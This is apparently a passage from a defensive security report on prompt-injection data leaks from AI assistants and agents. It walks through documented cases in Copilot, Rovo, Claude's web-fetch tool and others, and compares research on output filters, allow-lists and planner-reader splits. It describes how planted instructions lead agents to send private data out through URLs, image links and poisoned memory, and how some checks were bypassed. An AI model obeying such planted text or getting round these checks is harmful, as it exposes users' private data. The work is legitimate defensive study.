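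*Imprompter: Tricking LLM Agents into Improper Tool Use*, a paper from October 2024, describes an attack that uses unreadable hostile text. The researchers began with a plain instruction to pick out details from the conversation and put them in the address of an image. An automatic search then replaced the instruction with apparent gibberish that had the same effect on the model. They guided the search with sample conversations, each paired with the image link they wanted the model to write. The search requires access to a model's parameters, which are public only for open models, but Willison points out that gibberish found this way in earlier research often worked on closed models too.

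Someone who found such a prompt on a prompt-sharing website couldn't tell what it did, and a list of known bad phrases would probably miss it too. But the image link that the model has to write isn't disguised. The attack worked on several products, including Mistral's assistant Le Chat, where it could expose personal details from a user's chats. Mistral responded by restricting Markdown images in the renderer, which should work just as well against a prompt that nobody has seen before.

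### Allowed hosts that could receive stolen data

An allow-list protects data only if attackers can't retrieve what is sent to the hosts on it. In at least six products, attackers could retrieve data this way. Willison has gathered most of these cases on his blog, and several began with reports from PromptArmor, a company that tests the security of AI products.

| Product | What could leak | Host on the allow-list | Why it was unsafe | Vendor's response |
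|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, 2023 | Data from the chat | Google's own domains | Anyone could run a small program there | Google said it had fixed the leak |
| Writer, 2023 | Private documents | A commercial hosting network | Anyone could rent space there | Writer first denied that it was a security issue; the leak appeared fixed 19 days after the report |
| Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | Sales contacts' email addresses | A domain whose registration had expired | Anyone could register it | Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agent from writing links to untrusted domains |
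| Google Antigravity, 2025 | Source code and cloud passwords | A site for recording web requests | Anyone could read their own recordings | Google listed such leaks as a known issue that it was working to fix |
| Superhuman, 2026 | Dozens of emails, some financial or medical | Google Docs | Google Forms, on the same host, stores what it receives | Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix |
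| Claude Cowork, 2026 | The user's files | Anthropic's own service for developers | An attacker could have an account there | None reported |

The browser or the agent's network software enforced each list correctly. The vendor had trusted a host because of who ran it, without considering everything strangers could do there. Salesforce's domain was presumably safe when the company added it, so a developer also has to review the list from time to time.

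For some hosts, the rule has to cover the account as well as the host's name. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a post about an earlier leak from Claude through an allowed host, suggests letting Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The travel site's developer has an easier decision because her list needs only the weather service, and she can check whether that host stores files for the public, runs other people's programs or forwards requests.

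### Three flaws in Microsoft Copilot

Varonis, a data security company, published three flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants between January and August 2026. Each attack required the user to click once on a link to Copilot's own site. The link contained a prompt, which Copilot ran as if the user had typed it. An instruction hierarchy gives little protection against these attacks because the hostile text has the user's authority and doesn't have to contradict the developer's instructions.

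Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes the January flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The flaw exposed the user's name and location, a summary of the last conversation, and other facts that Copilot had learned about the user. No image was necessary, because Copilot could open web addresses itself. Microsoft's check removed private data from those addresses, but only in the first request. When Varonis asked Copilot to send an invented secret phrase twice, the check removed the phrase from the first request and missed it in the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to keep the assistant fast. Microsoft has patched the flaw, but Varonis doesn't say which component changed.

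The flaw in June affected Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which can search a company's email, calendars and files. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), a click could expose anything the user had permission to read, including security codes that other services send by email. Two output controls failed to prevent this. One converted any HTML in the reply into harmless text, but the browser displayed the reply while the model was still writing it, and requested the image before the conversion. The other was an allow-list of image hosts, but it included Bing, which has a search feature that fetches pictures from other sites and so passed the data on to the outside server.

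Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and rated it critical. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no attacks outside the researchers' demonstration. Varonis says the attack needed all three weaknesses: the prompt in the link, the late conversion and the forwarding by Bing. Repairing any one of them would therefore have stopped it. It isn't clear from the patch which one Microsoft repaired, or whether the other two still exist. Bing's main host was also on the list that Microsoft used to protect Bing Chat in 2023, so the company had treated it as a safe source of images for at least three years.

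The third flaw was again in Copilot Personal. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that Copilot could read a user's connected Gmail, Google Drive, calendar and OneDrive, and send what it found to an outside server by opening an address. In one test it retrieved an email that contained a password. Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026.

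Microsoft had patched Reprompt in January. Both flaws relied on Copilot opening an address with private data in it, and the patch seems to have closed one way around the check while leaving Copilot able to open such addresses. CoSnitch also included a separate weakness that let a web page write an instruction into Copilot's permanent memory when Copilot summarised the page. The instruction would stay there until the user deleted it, so an output filter would have to stop its effects in every later conversation.

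An assistant can also leak data through output displayed outside the chat window. In May 2026, Willison described such a leak in another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened a message, the inbox loaded outside images, which could expose download links for the user's OneDrive files. The links worked without a password. A filter on replies in the chat window would not have checked the message.

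### Two routes out of Atlassian's Rovo

Atlassian's assistant Rovo works across a company's Jira tickets, Confluence documents and any other connected services. Two security companies each found a different way data could leak through it, and only one of these leaks has a confirmed fix.

In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a file that contains a hidden instruction and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo then sends the contents of tickets and documents to an outside site by opening a URL that includes them. When the user returns to the chat, they see suggestions about the tickets and no trace of the leak. Atlassian didn't check whether Rovo had constructed the URL itself. Administrators could turn off web search for the whole organisation, but that setting didn't remove Rovo's tool for opening URLs.

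PromptArmor calls this a zero-click attack. The Hacker News (2026) objects that the user still has to upload the file and make a request, and says the accurate claim is that Rovo sends the data without requiring approval. PromptArmor reported the leak on 23 May 2026 and published on 5 August, when the attack still worked. The Hacker News found no confirmation of a fix as of 8 August.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) used a link containing a prompt, as in the Copilot attacks. According to The Hacker News, which cites the record on Bugcrowd, a service through which companies receive reports of security flaws, the researcher extracted a private access key from a Confluence page. The same method worked in tests on Jira and on data from connected Microsoft services. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July and paid $6,000 for the report.

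Atlassian hasn't said what it changed. If it changed only how Rovo treats a prompt in a link, Rovo could still open a URL containing private data when the instruction came another way. That would explain why PromptArmor's file still worked four weeks after the fix. Customers can't install a patch for either flaw, but they can limit which apps and groups have access to Rovo.

### The gap in Claude's web-fetch rules

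Anthropic had designed its web-fetch tool to prevent this kind of leak. According to *Web fetch tool*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude could open only addresses that the user had provided or that came from earlier searches and fetched pages. Ordinary code enforced the rule, so even if hostile text took complete control of the model, it couldn't make the tool open a new address with private data added to the end.

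*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) summarises how Ayush Paul got around the restriction on which addresses Claude may open. An attacker can write a page that Claude fetches and use it to supply the addresses Claude may open next. These addresses contain nothing private, but which ones Claude opens can still reveal private information. Paul's test site obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude knew from its memory of past conversations.

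Anthropic fixed the problem by preventing the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. This again changed a network rule rather than the model. The drawback is that Claude can no longer go from a page to one of its references unless the user or a search supplies the address. Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem and did not pay him.

The weakness was visible in advance. When Anthropic released the tool to developers in September 2025, its documentation listed fetched pages among the permitted sources of addresses and warned of a residual risk. The Hacker News described a comparable leak from ChatGPT in January 2026, six months before Willison's post. In 2025, Willison had also pointed out that the tool accepts any address in a user's message, even though many applications insert text from emails or web pages into that message before sending it to the model. Developers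 using the tool have to keep such text out of the message or restrict the tool to named domains.

### What a published leak can establish

Every fix whose location is known was made in the renderer, the network rules or the code around the model's tools. Vendors may also have trained their models to resist these attacks without announcing it. But vendors that had just received a working demonstration of an attack needed a fix they could test and release quickly, and training would only have made the attack work less often.

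A demonstration proves that a product could leak data under the conditions the researcher used, but it doesn't give an attack success rate, because researchers seldom report how many times they tried. A leak that works in only 5% of attempts will succeed on the first try for one researcher in twenty. OpenAI said that a 2025 attack on ChatGPT worked in 50% of tests, but such figures are rare.

Publication makes the problem worse, since an attack that fails rarely becomes a blog post. Suppose that a hundred researchers each make one attempt on a product, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

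1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

Readers would probably see one dramatic report and none of the 99 or so failures. Companies such as Varonis and PromptArmor also have a reason to emphasise the danger because they sell security services, although the vendors' patches confirm that many of the flaws were real.

The number of reports about a product is a poor measure of its safety. Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, published about one report a day in August 2025, across many products. A product may have many reports because it is weak, because it is popular or because its maker pays for them. A flaw may also have been exploited even if no victims are known. Varonis has seen no evidence of attacks with CoSnitch, and the two Rovo reports mention none, but users would have noticed nothing unusual during several of these leaks.

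Incidents reveal more about output filters than about models. One successful attack on a model could be luck, but the flaws in the filters were mostly fixed features of the software. Copilot's check skipped the second request because of how Microsoft had built it, and would presumably have done so every time. A test that sent only single requests could have measured a miss rate close to zero, even though the check would have missed close to 100% of attempts by an attacker who knew about the gap.

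## Two tests of output filters

Two 2026 laboratory studies of output filters lead to different advice. One reports that a simple filter, which searched a chatbot's replies for secret text, let none of it through in 15,000 attacks. The other found filters of this kind easy to get around and recommends controls that never read the content. The first result depends heavily on how the researchers counted leaks.

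### Nine defences and an attacker that learns

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot three secrets to guard. Most of the team work at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and one author is at the University of Michigan. The paper recommends Swept AI's product by name.

The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google's safety filters switched off. Its system prompt contained the bot's name, five general instructions and three secrets: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. A second copy of Gemini played a user trying to get the secrets. This was direct injection, and a successful attack put a secret in the reply, where the attacker could read it.

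The attacking program sent ten messages per round. Code scored each reply, giving 0.30 for each secret, 0.10 for the bot's name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more consecutive words from the system prompt. Based on the chatbot's replies, the program rewrote the five highest-scoring attacks for the next round and tried new approaches from a library of more than 40. Any score above zero counted as a leak, and the team called a score of 0.9 critical.

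The long test of each defence ended when a reply scored 0.9 or after 500 rounds.

| Defence | First critical leak | Attacks by then |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of incoming messages by code and a classifier | Round 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | Round 49 | 490 |
| Tags marking the user's message as data | Round 84 | 840 |
| A stated ranking of the system prompt above the user | Round 247 | 2,470 |
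| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 | 2,770 |
| Output filter | None | |
| All of the above | None | |
| All of the above except the output filter | None, but 23 minor leaks | |

The ninth configuration, a chatbot with no defence, had already revealed its whole prompt by the ninth round of an earlier, shorter test.

That shorter test, of 25 rounds, shows that a brief evaluation can mislead. The chatbot with security rules at both ends of its prompt leaked once in 250 attacks, and that leak scored 0.05. In the long test, it leaked in 3.8% of attacks, and its worst reply scored 0.95. Deep and colleagues warn against relying on tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds. Even 100 rounds would have missed the critical leaks in two of their own defences, because those leaks came after round 240.

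The team also checked whether Gemini was unusually vulnerable. With their default safety settings but no added defence, Gemini and GPT-5.4 both revealed everything within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6's largest leak came after 300 rounds, when it revealed all three secrets in one reply. However, each model wrote the attacks against itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a weaker or less willing attacker. None of these runs included the output filter.

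### Why the filter's zero was nearly certain

The output filter blocked any reply that contained pieces of the system prompt, and the scorer looked for such pieces too. The filter therefore removed the replies that would have scored above zero. Deep and colleagues concede that both the filter and the scorer rely on matching exact text, so a paraphrased or disguised secret would pass the filter and still score zero. Their zero means only that no secret appeared word for word in the replies that passed the filter.

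The paper describes the filter once as matching pieces of the system prompt and once as matching only the known secrets. The first description fits the results better. If the filter had matched only the three secrets, the bot's name would probably have got through in at least one of the thousands of replies and scored 0.10, but the highest score in the filtered runs was 0.00.

Using the same method for both also weakened the attack. The program had worn down the other defences over hundreds of rounds by building on its highest-scoring attempts, but against the filter every attempt scored zero, which left it very little to learn from. It could still try something else when a message was blocked. But if a disguised secret had got through, the program would have scored that attack as a failure, like the rest, and would not have singled it out to build on.

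The runs with the filter alone still provide some evidence. The chatbot behind the filter had no other protection, and undefended Gemini leaked in about 20 of 100 attacks even with its default safety settings on. So the filter probably had to block many replies containing exact text, and it missed none that the scorer could detect. This matters because some filters in shipped products failed due to ordinary bugs. But the paper doesn't report how many replies the filter blocked, so nobody can calculate its miss rate.

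The runs with all the defences combined provide much less evidence about the filter. When the team removed the filter from that combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the highest score was 0.10. Leaking a single secret scores 0.30, so none of those replies contained one in plain text. They must have contained the bot's name or a phrase or two from the instructions. If the chatbot behaved the same way with the filter in place, there may have been no secrets for the filter to catch in the combined runs.

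If only leaked secrets count, the combined defences did as well without the filter as with it, at least over 5,000 attacks and under this scoring. Deep and colleagues' main conclusion, that layered defences limit the damage but can't prevent leaks, is therefore true only if a leaked name or phrase also counts.

The figure of 15,000 is in doubt. The team ran the filter alone three times and the combined defences three times, with 5,000 attacks per run. That makes 30,000 attacks, but the paper gives 15,000 as the total for all six runs. Elsewhere it reports 15,000 for the filter alone, which would fit three runs of 5,000. This seems more likely, although the paper's overall count of "more than 20,000" attacks would then be oddly low, since the other long runs add about 12,000 and would bring the total to about 42,000. If 15,000 is the total for all six runs, the filter alone faced only about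 half that many attacks, and its result of zero would be weaker evidence.

The paper also misstates its main finding. When comparing its results with earlier work, it claims complete disclosure "across all nine configurations tested", but its own results show no leak from two of them.

The paper doesn't measure how often the filter blocks harmless replies, which a developer would also want to know. Deep and colleagues note that a phrase such as "be helpful" could appear in any response. A filter that looks for pieces of the system prompt could therefore block harmless replies if it counts short pieces as matches.

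### When the attacker has to name the secret

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that evaluated output filtering under adaptive pressure, two years before Deep and colleagues wrote that nobody had done so. Teams protected a six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B. Besides writing instructions, they could add a filter in code, a second model that edited the reply, or both. The organisers accepted 44 defences after checking that each still allowed useful answers to unrelated questions.

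Other teams then attacked them in 137,063 conversations, of which about 4% succeeded. Every one of the 44 defences failed at least once.

The contest counted an attack as successful when the team submitted the correct secret, regardless of what the reply looked like. A disguised leak therefore counted if the attacker could work out what it meant. Deep and colleagues' scorer did not check whether the attacker had learned the secret.

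The contest results can't be used to estimate how often filters fail, because filters were optional and the models are now old. But all three winning defences included a filter written in code, and attackers still beat all three defences. The organisers concluded that filtering is extremely difficult even when the defender knows exactly which short string to protect.

Researchers can improve an automatic scorer without human attackers. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to turn disguised replies back into plain text before measuring how much had leaked. With the same step, Deep and colleagues' scorer could have counted many of the leaks it misses, which would have given the attacking program scores to learn from.

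The ranking of defences can also change with the test. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) used two adaptive attacks on four models to test a tool that checks incoming messages for the gradual pattern of an extraction attempt. A filter-based defence leaked more than this tool in every setting, whereas in Deep and colleagues' study the screen on incoming messages was the first defence to fail. The research team was testing its own tool, and the two studies used different filters and screens, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere.

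### The same request in different words

In the other main study, the attack comes from a web page, as in the travel assistant's case. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, built an agent that reads a page for a user with a harmless request, such as a summary. The agent also holds a made-up session token. Its instructions allow it to send the token to only one trusted host and forbid it to show the token to the user. After reading the page, the agent takes a single action, either sending data to an address or finishing with a message. The tools only record what the agent tries to do, so no data leaves the computer.

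Each trial uses a clean page and an attacked one. The attack succeeds if the agent keeps the token safe with the clean page and leaks it with the attacked one, either to an untrusted host or in its reply.

GPT-4o leaked in none of 200 trials with plainly worded attacks. Rahman and Kim then reworded the request to read like part of the task, and GPT-4o leaked in 64 of 160 trials (40%).

That 40% is an average over very different attacks. In 20 of the 160 trials, the request kept its original wording, and none of these succeeded, so the rate for the reworded attacks alone is 64 out of 140, or 46%. Of the seven rewordings, two worked every time and two never did. A second run of the same 160 trials gave 51 leaks (32%). Rahman and Kim therefore take the percentage to describe the wordings they happened to choose.

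An attacker would choose the most effective wording. The researchers rewrote one of their strongest attacks in five ways, and these versions succeeded in 52% of trials on average. An attacker who tried three of the five at random would have a 96% chance of finding one that worked, but they would be starting from an attack already known to be effective. When the researchers wrote 13 attacks from scratch, the attacks failed in all 130 trials.

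Five of the six models leaked much more often after the rewording. The exception was Mistral 7B, whose rate rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%. All six are older or small models, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current frontier models would leak.

The instruction to keep the token confidential made hardly any difference. GPT-4o leaked it in 32% of reworded trials with the instruction and 38% without it, a gap well within the variation between runs. With a broader version that forbade sending the token "in any form", there were no leaks in 120 trials. With a version that listed specific forbidden actions but left out that phrase, GPT-4o leaked the token in 49% of trials.

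In Rahman and Kim's separate check on incoming pages, GPT-4o mini was asked only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or send a secret. It flagged all 80 attacked pages and none of the clean ones. The tests were so different that this may not contradict Deep and colleagues' result for incoming messages. Rahman and Kim's detector checked a fixed set of pages, using a prompt written for this type of attack, while Deep and colleagues' screen was tested against a program that kept rewriting its messages until one got through.

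### Forty-eight trials on ChatGPT

Rahman and Kim also tried some of the reworded attacks on the ChatGPT product, using their own account and a made-up secret. ChatGPT did not leak the secret in any of the 48 valid trials. GPT-4o had leaked in up to 100% of trials with the same attacks when accessed directly through OpenAI's API.

The researchers don't claim to know why. They list five possible explanations: a different model, a tool that cleans web pages before the model reads them, a classifier that detects injections, a stricter system prompt, or an output channel that is easier to guard. The last deserves particular attention because the agent in the laboratory could leak the token through a tool call, while the ChatGPT test involved no connected tools and counted only secrets that appeared in the reply.

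OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a safeguard that detects when the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. This safeguard doesn't obviously explain the result, because the test looked for the secret in the reply. The 48 trials also don't show whether the safeguard works.

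### Checking only the destination

To find out where a check should go, Rahman and Kim first built a filter that blocked outgoing calls containing the token and addressed to an untrusted host. It stopped every plain-text leak. They point out that this was inevitable because the filter blocks exactly what they define as a leak. Deep and colleagues' filter and scorer are circular in the same way, but they present their result of zero as a discovery in their abstract. A filter that must recognise the content fails when the content is changed into a form the filter doesn't cover.

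A destination allow-list drops the test for the token and checks only the host, so transforming the content can't help the attacker.

Rahman and Kim report an attack success rate of 0% for the allow-list and again describe this as true by construction. The allow-list that Lan and colleagues tested also stopped every request. Their agent still completed the attacker's request in about 57% of runs when it combined two prompt-based defences without an allow-list.

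An allow-list can block legitimate traffic. Rahman and Kim's test couldn't have shown this, because their agent never had a good reason to contact a host outside the list. How much legitimate traffic a list blocks depends on whether the developer can name every host the application needs. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives an easy case, an agent that copies records from a customer database into Salesforce and so needs to reach only those two services. If an assistant researches any topic on the open web, its developer can't name the hosts in advance.

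*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) points out that an allow-list also does little against harm that stays inside the application, such as a malicious database query.

A shopping agent can do harm without leaving its permitted sites. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user has asked to reorder a shirt. The agent reads the user's email to get a checkout code and finds an advertisement containing an instruction to buy diet pills too. Both purchases go through the same shop, and nothing in the second order shows that it came from the advertisement.

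The proposed solution is to record where each value came from and check this before each tool call. For example, a rule might require the product number to come from the user's order history. If the agent breaks the rule, the software blocks the purchase, explains why, and lists the records the agent may use. The agent can then correct the order and continue the task. Across four benchmarks, attack success rates fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%, and on some benchmarks the agents completed more tasks than with no defence.

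Rahman and Kim recommend the same principle for agents whose destinations can't be limited. Applying it takes more work than using an allow-list, because someone has to write rules for each kind of task. Summers and colleagues had a model generate most of their rules from a few hand-written examples. Some of the rules also search an outgoing message for a known value, such as a social security number, so they have the same weakness as any other content filter.

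### Separating the planner from the reader

An allow-list controls where data can go. The other control that brought leaks to zero keeps the secret away from whatever reads the hostile text, by splitting the agent between two models or two separate uses of the same model. The planner receives the user's request and selects which tools to call, but is never given the web page. The reader summarises the page without access to the secret or the tools.

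If a page contains an instruction to send the token somewhere, the reader can't follow it, because it has neither the token nor any means of sending anything. The planner has both but never receives the instruction, because ordinary code passes the summary to the user without putting it in the planner's prompt.

Rahman and Kim compared this split with other defences on Llama 3.1 8B. The percentages are for the reworded attacks.

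| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Page text in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a version of the model trained to ignore planted instructions | 32.5% |
| Planner and reader | 0% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% by construction |

The differences among the first three rows are too small to rank them, given how much the rate had varied between identical runs of GPT-4o. SecAlign did stop all 20 attempts with a standard planted instruction, the kind of attack it was trained to resist. The same instruction worked every time on the unprotected model. However, SecAlign's training covered text tasks, and Rahman and Kim used it in an agent with tools.

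The software around the model also had a large effect. With no added defence, Llama 3.1 8B leaked in 62.5% of reworded trials in the researchers' first agent and 21.2% in this one.

As Rahman and Kim say, the split had no successful attacks largely because of its design, since the reader can't reveal a token it has never received. They also mention one slip by the planner in 100 runs, but don't explain how this fits with the absence of successful attacks.

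The split preserved 90% of the agent's usefulness, meaning the summary named the page's main subjects in nine of ten runs. Ten runs are very few, and the task was unusually convenient because the plan for summarising a page is the same whatever the page contains.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on harder tasks involving email, banking, messaging and travel, using a fuller version of the split called CaMeL. In CaMeL, the planner writes a short program before seeing any outside data, and ordinary software then runs it. CaMeL substantially reduced the share of tasks the agents completed, though by less for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

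Most of the failures arose because the planner committed to a program too early. Suppose a traveller asks the assistant to do whatever a hotel's email requires to confirm a booking, and the hotel has asked for a deposit and a copy of a form. An ordinary agent would read the email and then take both steps, but the planner has to write its program without knowing what the email says. A better planner can allow for more possibilities, which may be why the strongest models lost less.

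In return, CaMeL cut average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the 12.9% came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attack success rates of 36.1% and 24.6% without protection. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so for that model CaMeL had drawbacks but no measurable benefit on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might well have succeeded against the unprotected GPT-5.5.

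The remaining 0.2% came from requests between agents. Each task involved several agents, each with its own planner and reader. One agent would include text from a web page in its request to another, whose planner then treated the whole request as trusted. When the team made agents pass such text separately from their instructions, no attack succeeded in 949 attempts per model. A developer who protects each agent individually therefore still has to check what the agents send one another.

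A split wouldn't keep image links out of the travel assistant's summaries either, because a hostile page can still influence the reader, which writes the summary. But if the developer gives the reader only the page, not the rest of the conversation, the reader has no private data to put in the link. The attacker's host might then receive a request that reveals little more than that someone had opened the summary, much like the request with the city left blank in the ten imagined trials.

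### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies conclude that a model shouldn't be solely responsible for protecting its secrets, but they disagree about whether a filter that looks for those secrets is enough. Deep and colleagues call it sufficient to prevent all leaks in their tests and make it their main recommendation. Rahman and Kim consider it a partial measure that makes attacks harder.

The two studies disagree partly because their attackers differ. In Deep and colleagues' study, the attacker is the user, and the secret only has to appear on the user's screen. An allow-list can't help because there is no outside host to block. A planner and reader can't help either, because the user's message goes straight to the planner, which holds the secret. The developer can still filter the reply or, better, keep secrets out of the system prompt, as Deep and colleagues also recommend. In Rahman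 and Kim's study, the token usually has to travel to the attacker's host, so the developer can check its destination.

Rahman and Kim have the stronger evidence on whether content filters hold up against a capable attacker, because they tried to defeat their own filter and succeeded. Deep and colleagues' scoring couldn't have detected that kind of failure. Deep and colleagues' results do support using a text-matching filter to catch plain leaks, and they show convincingly that single prompt-based defences can appear to work for hundreds of attacks before they fail.

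Rahman and Kim's agent took only one action per trial, so their results of zero don't show what would happen if an agent tried again after a refusal or sent data out over several steps. An allow-list should still work in those cases, as long as it covers every route out and attackers can't collect data from the permitted hosts. Rahman and Kim's content filter might do even worse there than it did in the study.

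An allow-list is fairly clearly the better choice for the travel assistant. Deep and colleagues' filter searched for a short list of secrets, but every traveller's conversation contains different private details, which the developer can't list in advance. The allow-list needs to contain only the weather service's host, so it doesn't have to recognise a home address or a passport number.

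## What failure rates would make an output filter sufficient

The developer of an assistant that browses the whole web can't use an allow-list, so they may have to rely on a filter that inspects what the model sends. Whether that filter is good enough depends on how often the model produces a payload, how often the filter misses one, and how many times attackers try.

### From one attack to ten thousand

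Call the emission rate e and the miss rate q. An attack succeeds if the model emits the payload and the filter then lets it through, so a single attack succeeds with probability e × q and fails with probability 1 − eq. If N attacks are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − eq)^N, which gives

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − eq)^N.

The formula slightly overstates the risk because it counts every payload that gets past the filter as a success, even one like the image link with the city left blank in the ten imagined trials.

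For an example, take e from IH-Benchmark, where McCauley and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 at medium reasoning effort gave way to 12.4% of the format requests planted in tool results. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts and the developer will accept a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. Then

(1 − 0.124q)^10,000 = 0.99.

Taking the 10,000th root of both sides gives 1 − 0.124q = 0.999998995, so

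q = 0.000001005 ÷ 0.124 = 0.0000081.

To be sufficient, the filter can miss no more than about one payload in 123,000. A filter that caught 99% of payloads would fall far short. It would have an even chance of letting at least one through within about 560 attacks, and would let through about 12 over 10,000 attacks.

The 10,000 attacks and the 1% are assumptions, and developers have to choose their own. If attackers make 10,000 attempts every month, a 1% monthly risk becomes 11% over a year. Attempts can also accumulate without further effort from the attacker, because each time an assistant reads a popular page with a planted instruction, that is another attempt.

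The right tolerance depends on what a leak would expose. For passport numbers, a 1% chance of any leak may already be too high. For the name of a city, the developer might accept an average of one leak in 10,000 attacks. The filter could then miss one payload in 1,240, about a hundred times as many as the 1% limit would allow.

The emission rate in the example is also a stand-in, because it comes mostly from requests for harmless formats. In the same benchmark, GPT 5.4 resisted every planted request to disclose information, so the rate for an image link carrying private data might be much lower.

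### What a test without failures can show

A filter that catches every payload in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the filter catches n independent payloads in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably plausible. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

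p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

By the rule of three, if a test of 300 payloads has no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would have no misses less than 5% of the time.

The rule applies to any event that never happened in a test, so it also covers GPT 5.4's record on disclosure. The model passed all 240 runs, which were 48 scenarios repeated five times each, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.25%. Repeating a scenario gives less information than writing a new one, so the real bound is somewhat higher. With e at 1.25%, the filter in the example could miss at most 80 payloads in a million, which is ten times as many as before but still a very demanding target.

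Rahman and Kim saw no leak in 48 trials on ChatGPT, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6.25% on the attack success rate. Their paper gives 7.4% because their method leaves a 2.5% chance above the bound instead of 5%. Neither figure is a bound on a filter's miss rate, because ChatGPT may never have emitted the secret.

Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on a chatbot with an output filter. If that total is right, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.02%. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak reaches 1% after only about 50 more attacks of the same kind, so the bound is sufficient for no more than that if 1% is the highest acceptable risk.

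The bound on the filter's miss rate depends on how many payloads reached it, a number the paper doesn't give.

| If the model emitted a payload in | Payloads reaching the filter | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack | 15,000 | 0.02% |
| One attack in five, as Gemini did with no added defence | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 23 attacks in 5,000, as the combined defences did without the filter | 69 | 4.3% |

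In the last row, the filter could miss one payload in 23, and a test of 15,000 attacks might well not reveal this. The bounds also cover only secrets that appear word for word.

Even the first row is far from what the example requires. To support a miss rate of 8.1 in a million, a filter would have to catch

3 ÷ 0.0000081 = about 370,000

emitted payloads without a miss. A tester who relied on GPT 5.4 to produce them at a rate of 12.4% would have to send about three million attacks. If the filter missed a single payload, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, and the tester would need about 585,000 payloads to support the same limit.

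If the model resists more attacks, the filter can miss a larger share of the outputs it is meant to catch. The next table changes only the emission rate and keeps the 10,000 attacks and the 1% tolerance.

| Emission rate | Source of the rate | Miss rate the filter may have | Payloads to catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Anthropic's figure for single attempts on Claude Opus 5 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
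| 12.4% | GPT 5.4 and planted format requests | 1 in 123,000 | 370,000 |
| 88.1% | The small agent that Lan and colleagues tested | 1 in 877,000 | 2.6 million |

Anthropic's 0.2% is an attack success rate, so the emission rate for those attacks may have been higher. Emission rates can differ between models, so a filter that is sufficient behind one model could be inadequate behind another. A vendor who sells a filter separately can't truthfully call it sufficient without naming the model and the expected number of attacks.

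### Testing with saved payloads

The tester can save payloads that models have emitted, make variations of them, and send these straight to the filter, so she doesn't have to get a model to misbehave 370,000 times.

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, tests its filter on saved outputs for a related reason. Its small test model gave dangerous instructions on some runs and refused the same prompt on others, so a live test could not separate the model's refusals from the filter's effect. The filter, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, blocked all four dangerous outputs in the saved set and none of the three harmless ones.

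This is the right thing to count, but four payloads are far too few. The rule of three is accurate only for samples of about 30 or more. The exact calculation for four gives an upper bound of 53%, so the classifier could be missing half of all such outputs.

The saved payloads also have to differ from one another. A filter written in ordinary code treats the same payload the same way every time, so sending one image link 370,000 times counts as one test. If the filter misses a payload and its developer fixes the fault, rerunning the old set will confirm the repair. But the set no longer provides independent evidence of the miss rate, because the developer has adjusted the filter to pass it. A new estimate requires payloads she hasn't seen.

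### When attackers choose the payload

A filter's miss rate depends on the mix of payloads it receives, which attackers control, so no single rate holds for every attacker.

A filter's miss rate can change greatly when someone tries to defeat it. Rahman and Kim tried to defeat their own filters by asking GPT-4o to write the secret token in six forms, one plain and five disguised. With no filter, the token got out in 56.7% of 120 trials. A filter that searched for the exact token reduced this only to 50.0%, because it caught the plain form and none of the disguised ones. It therefore missed about 88% of the leaks in this mix.

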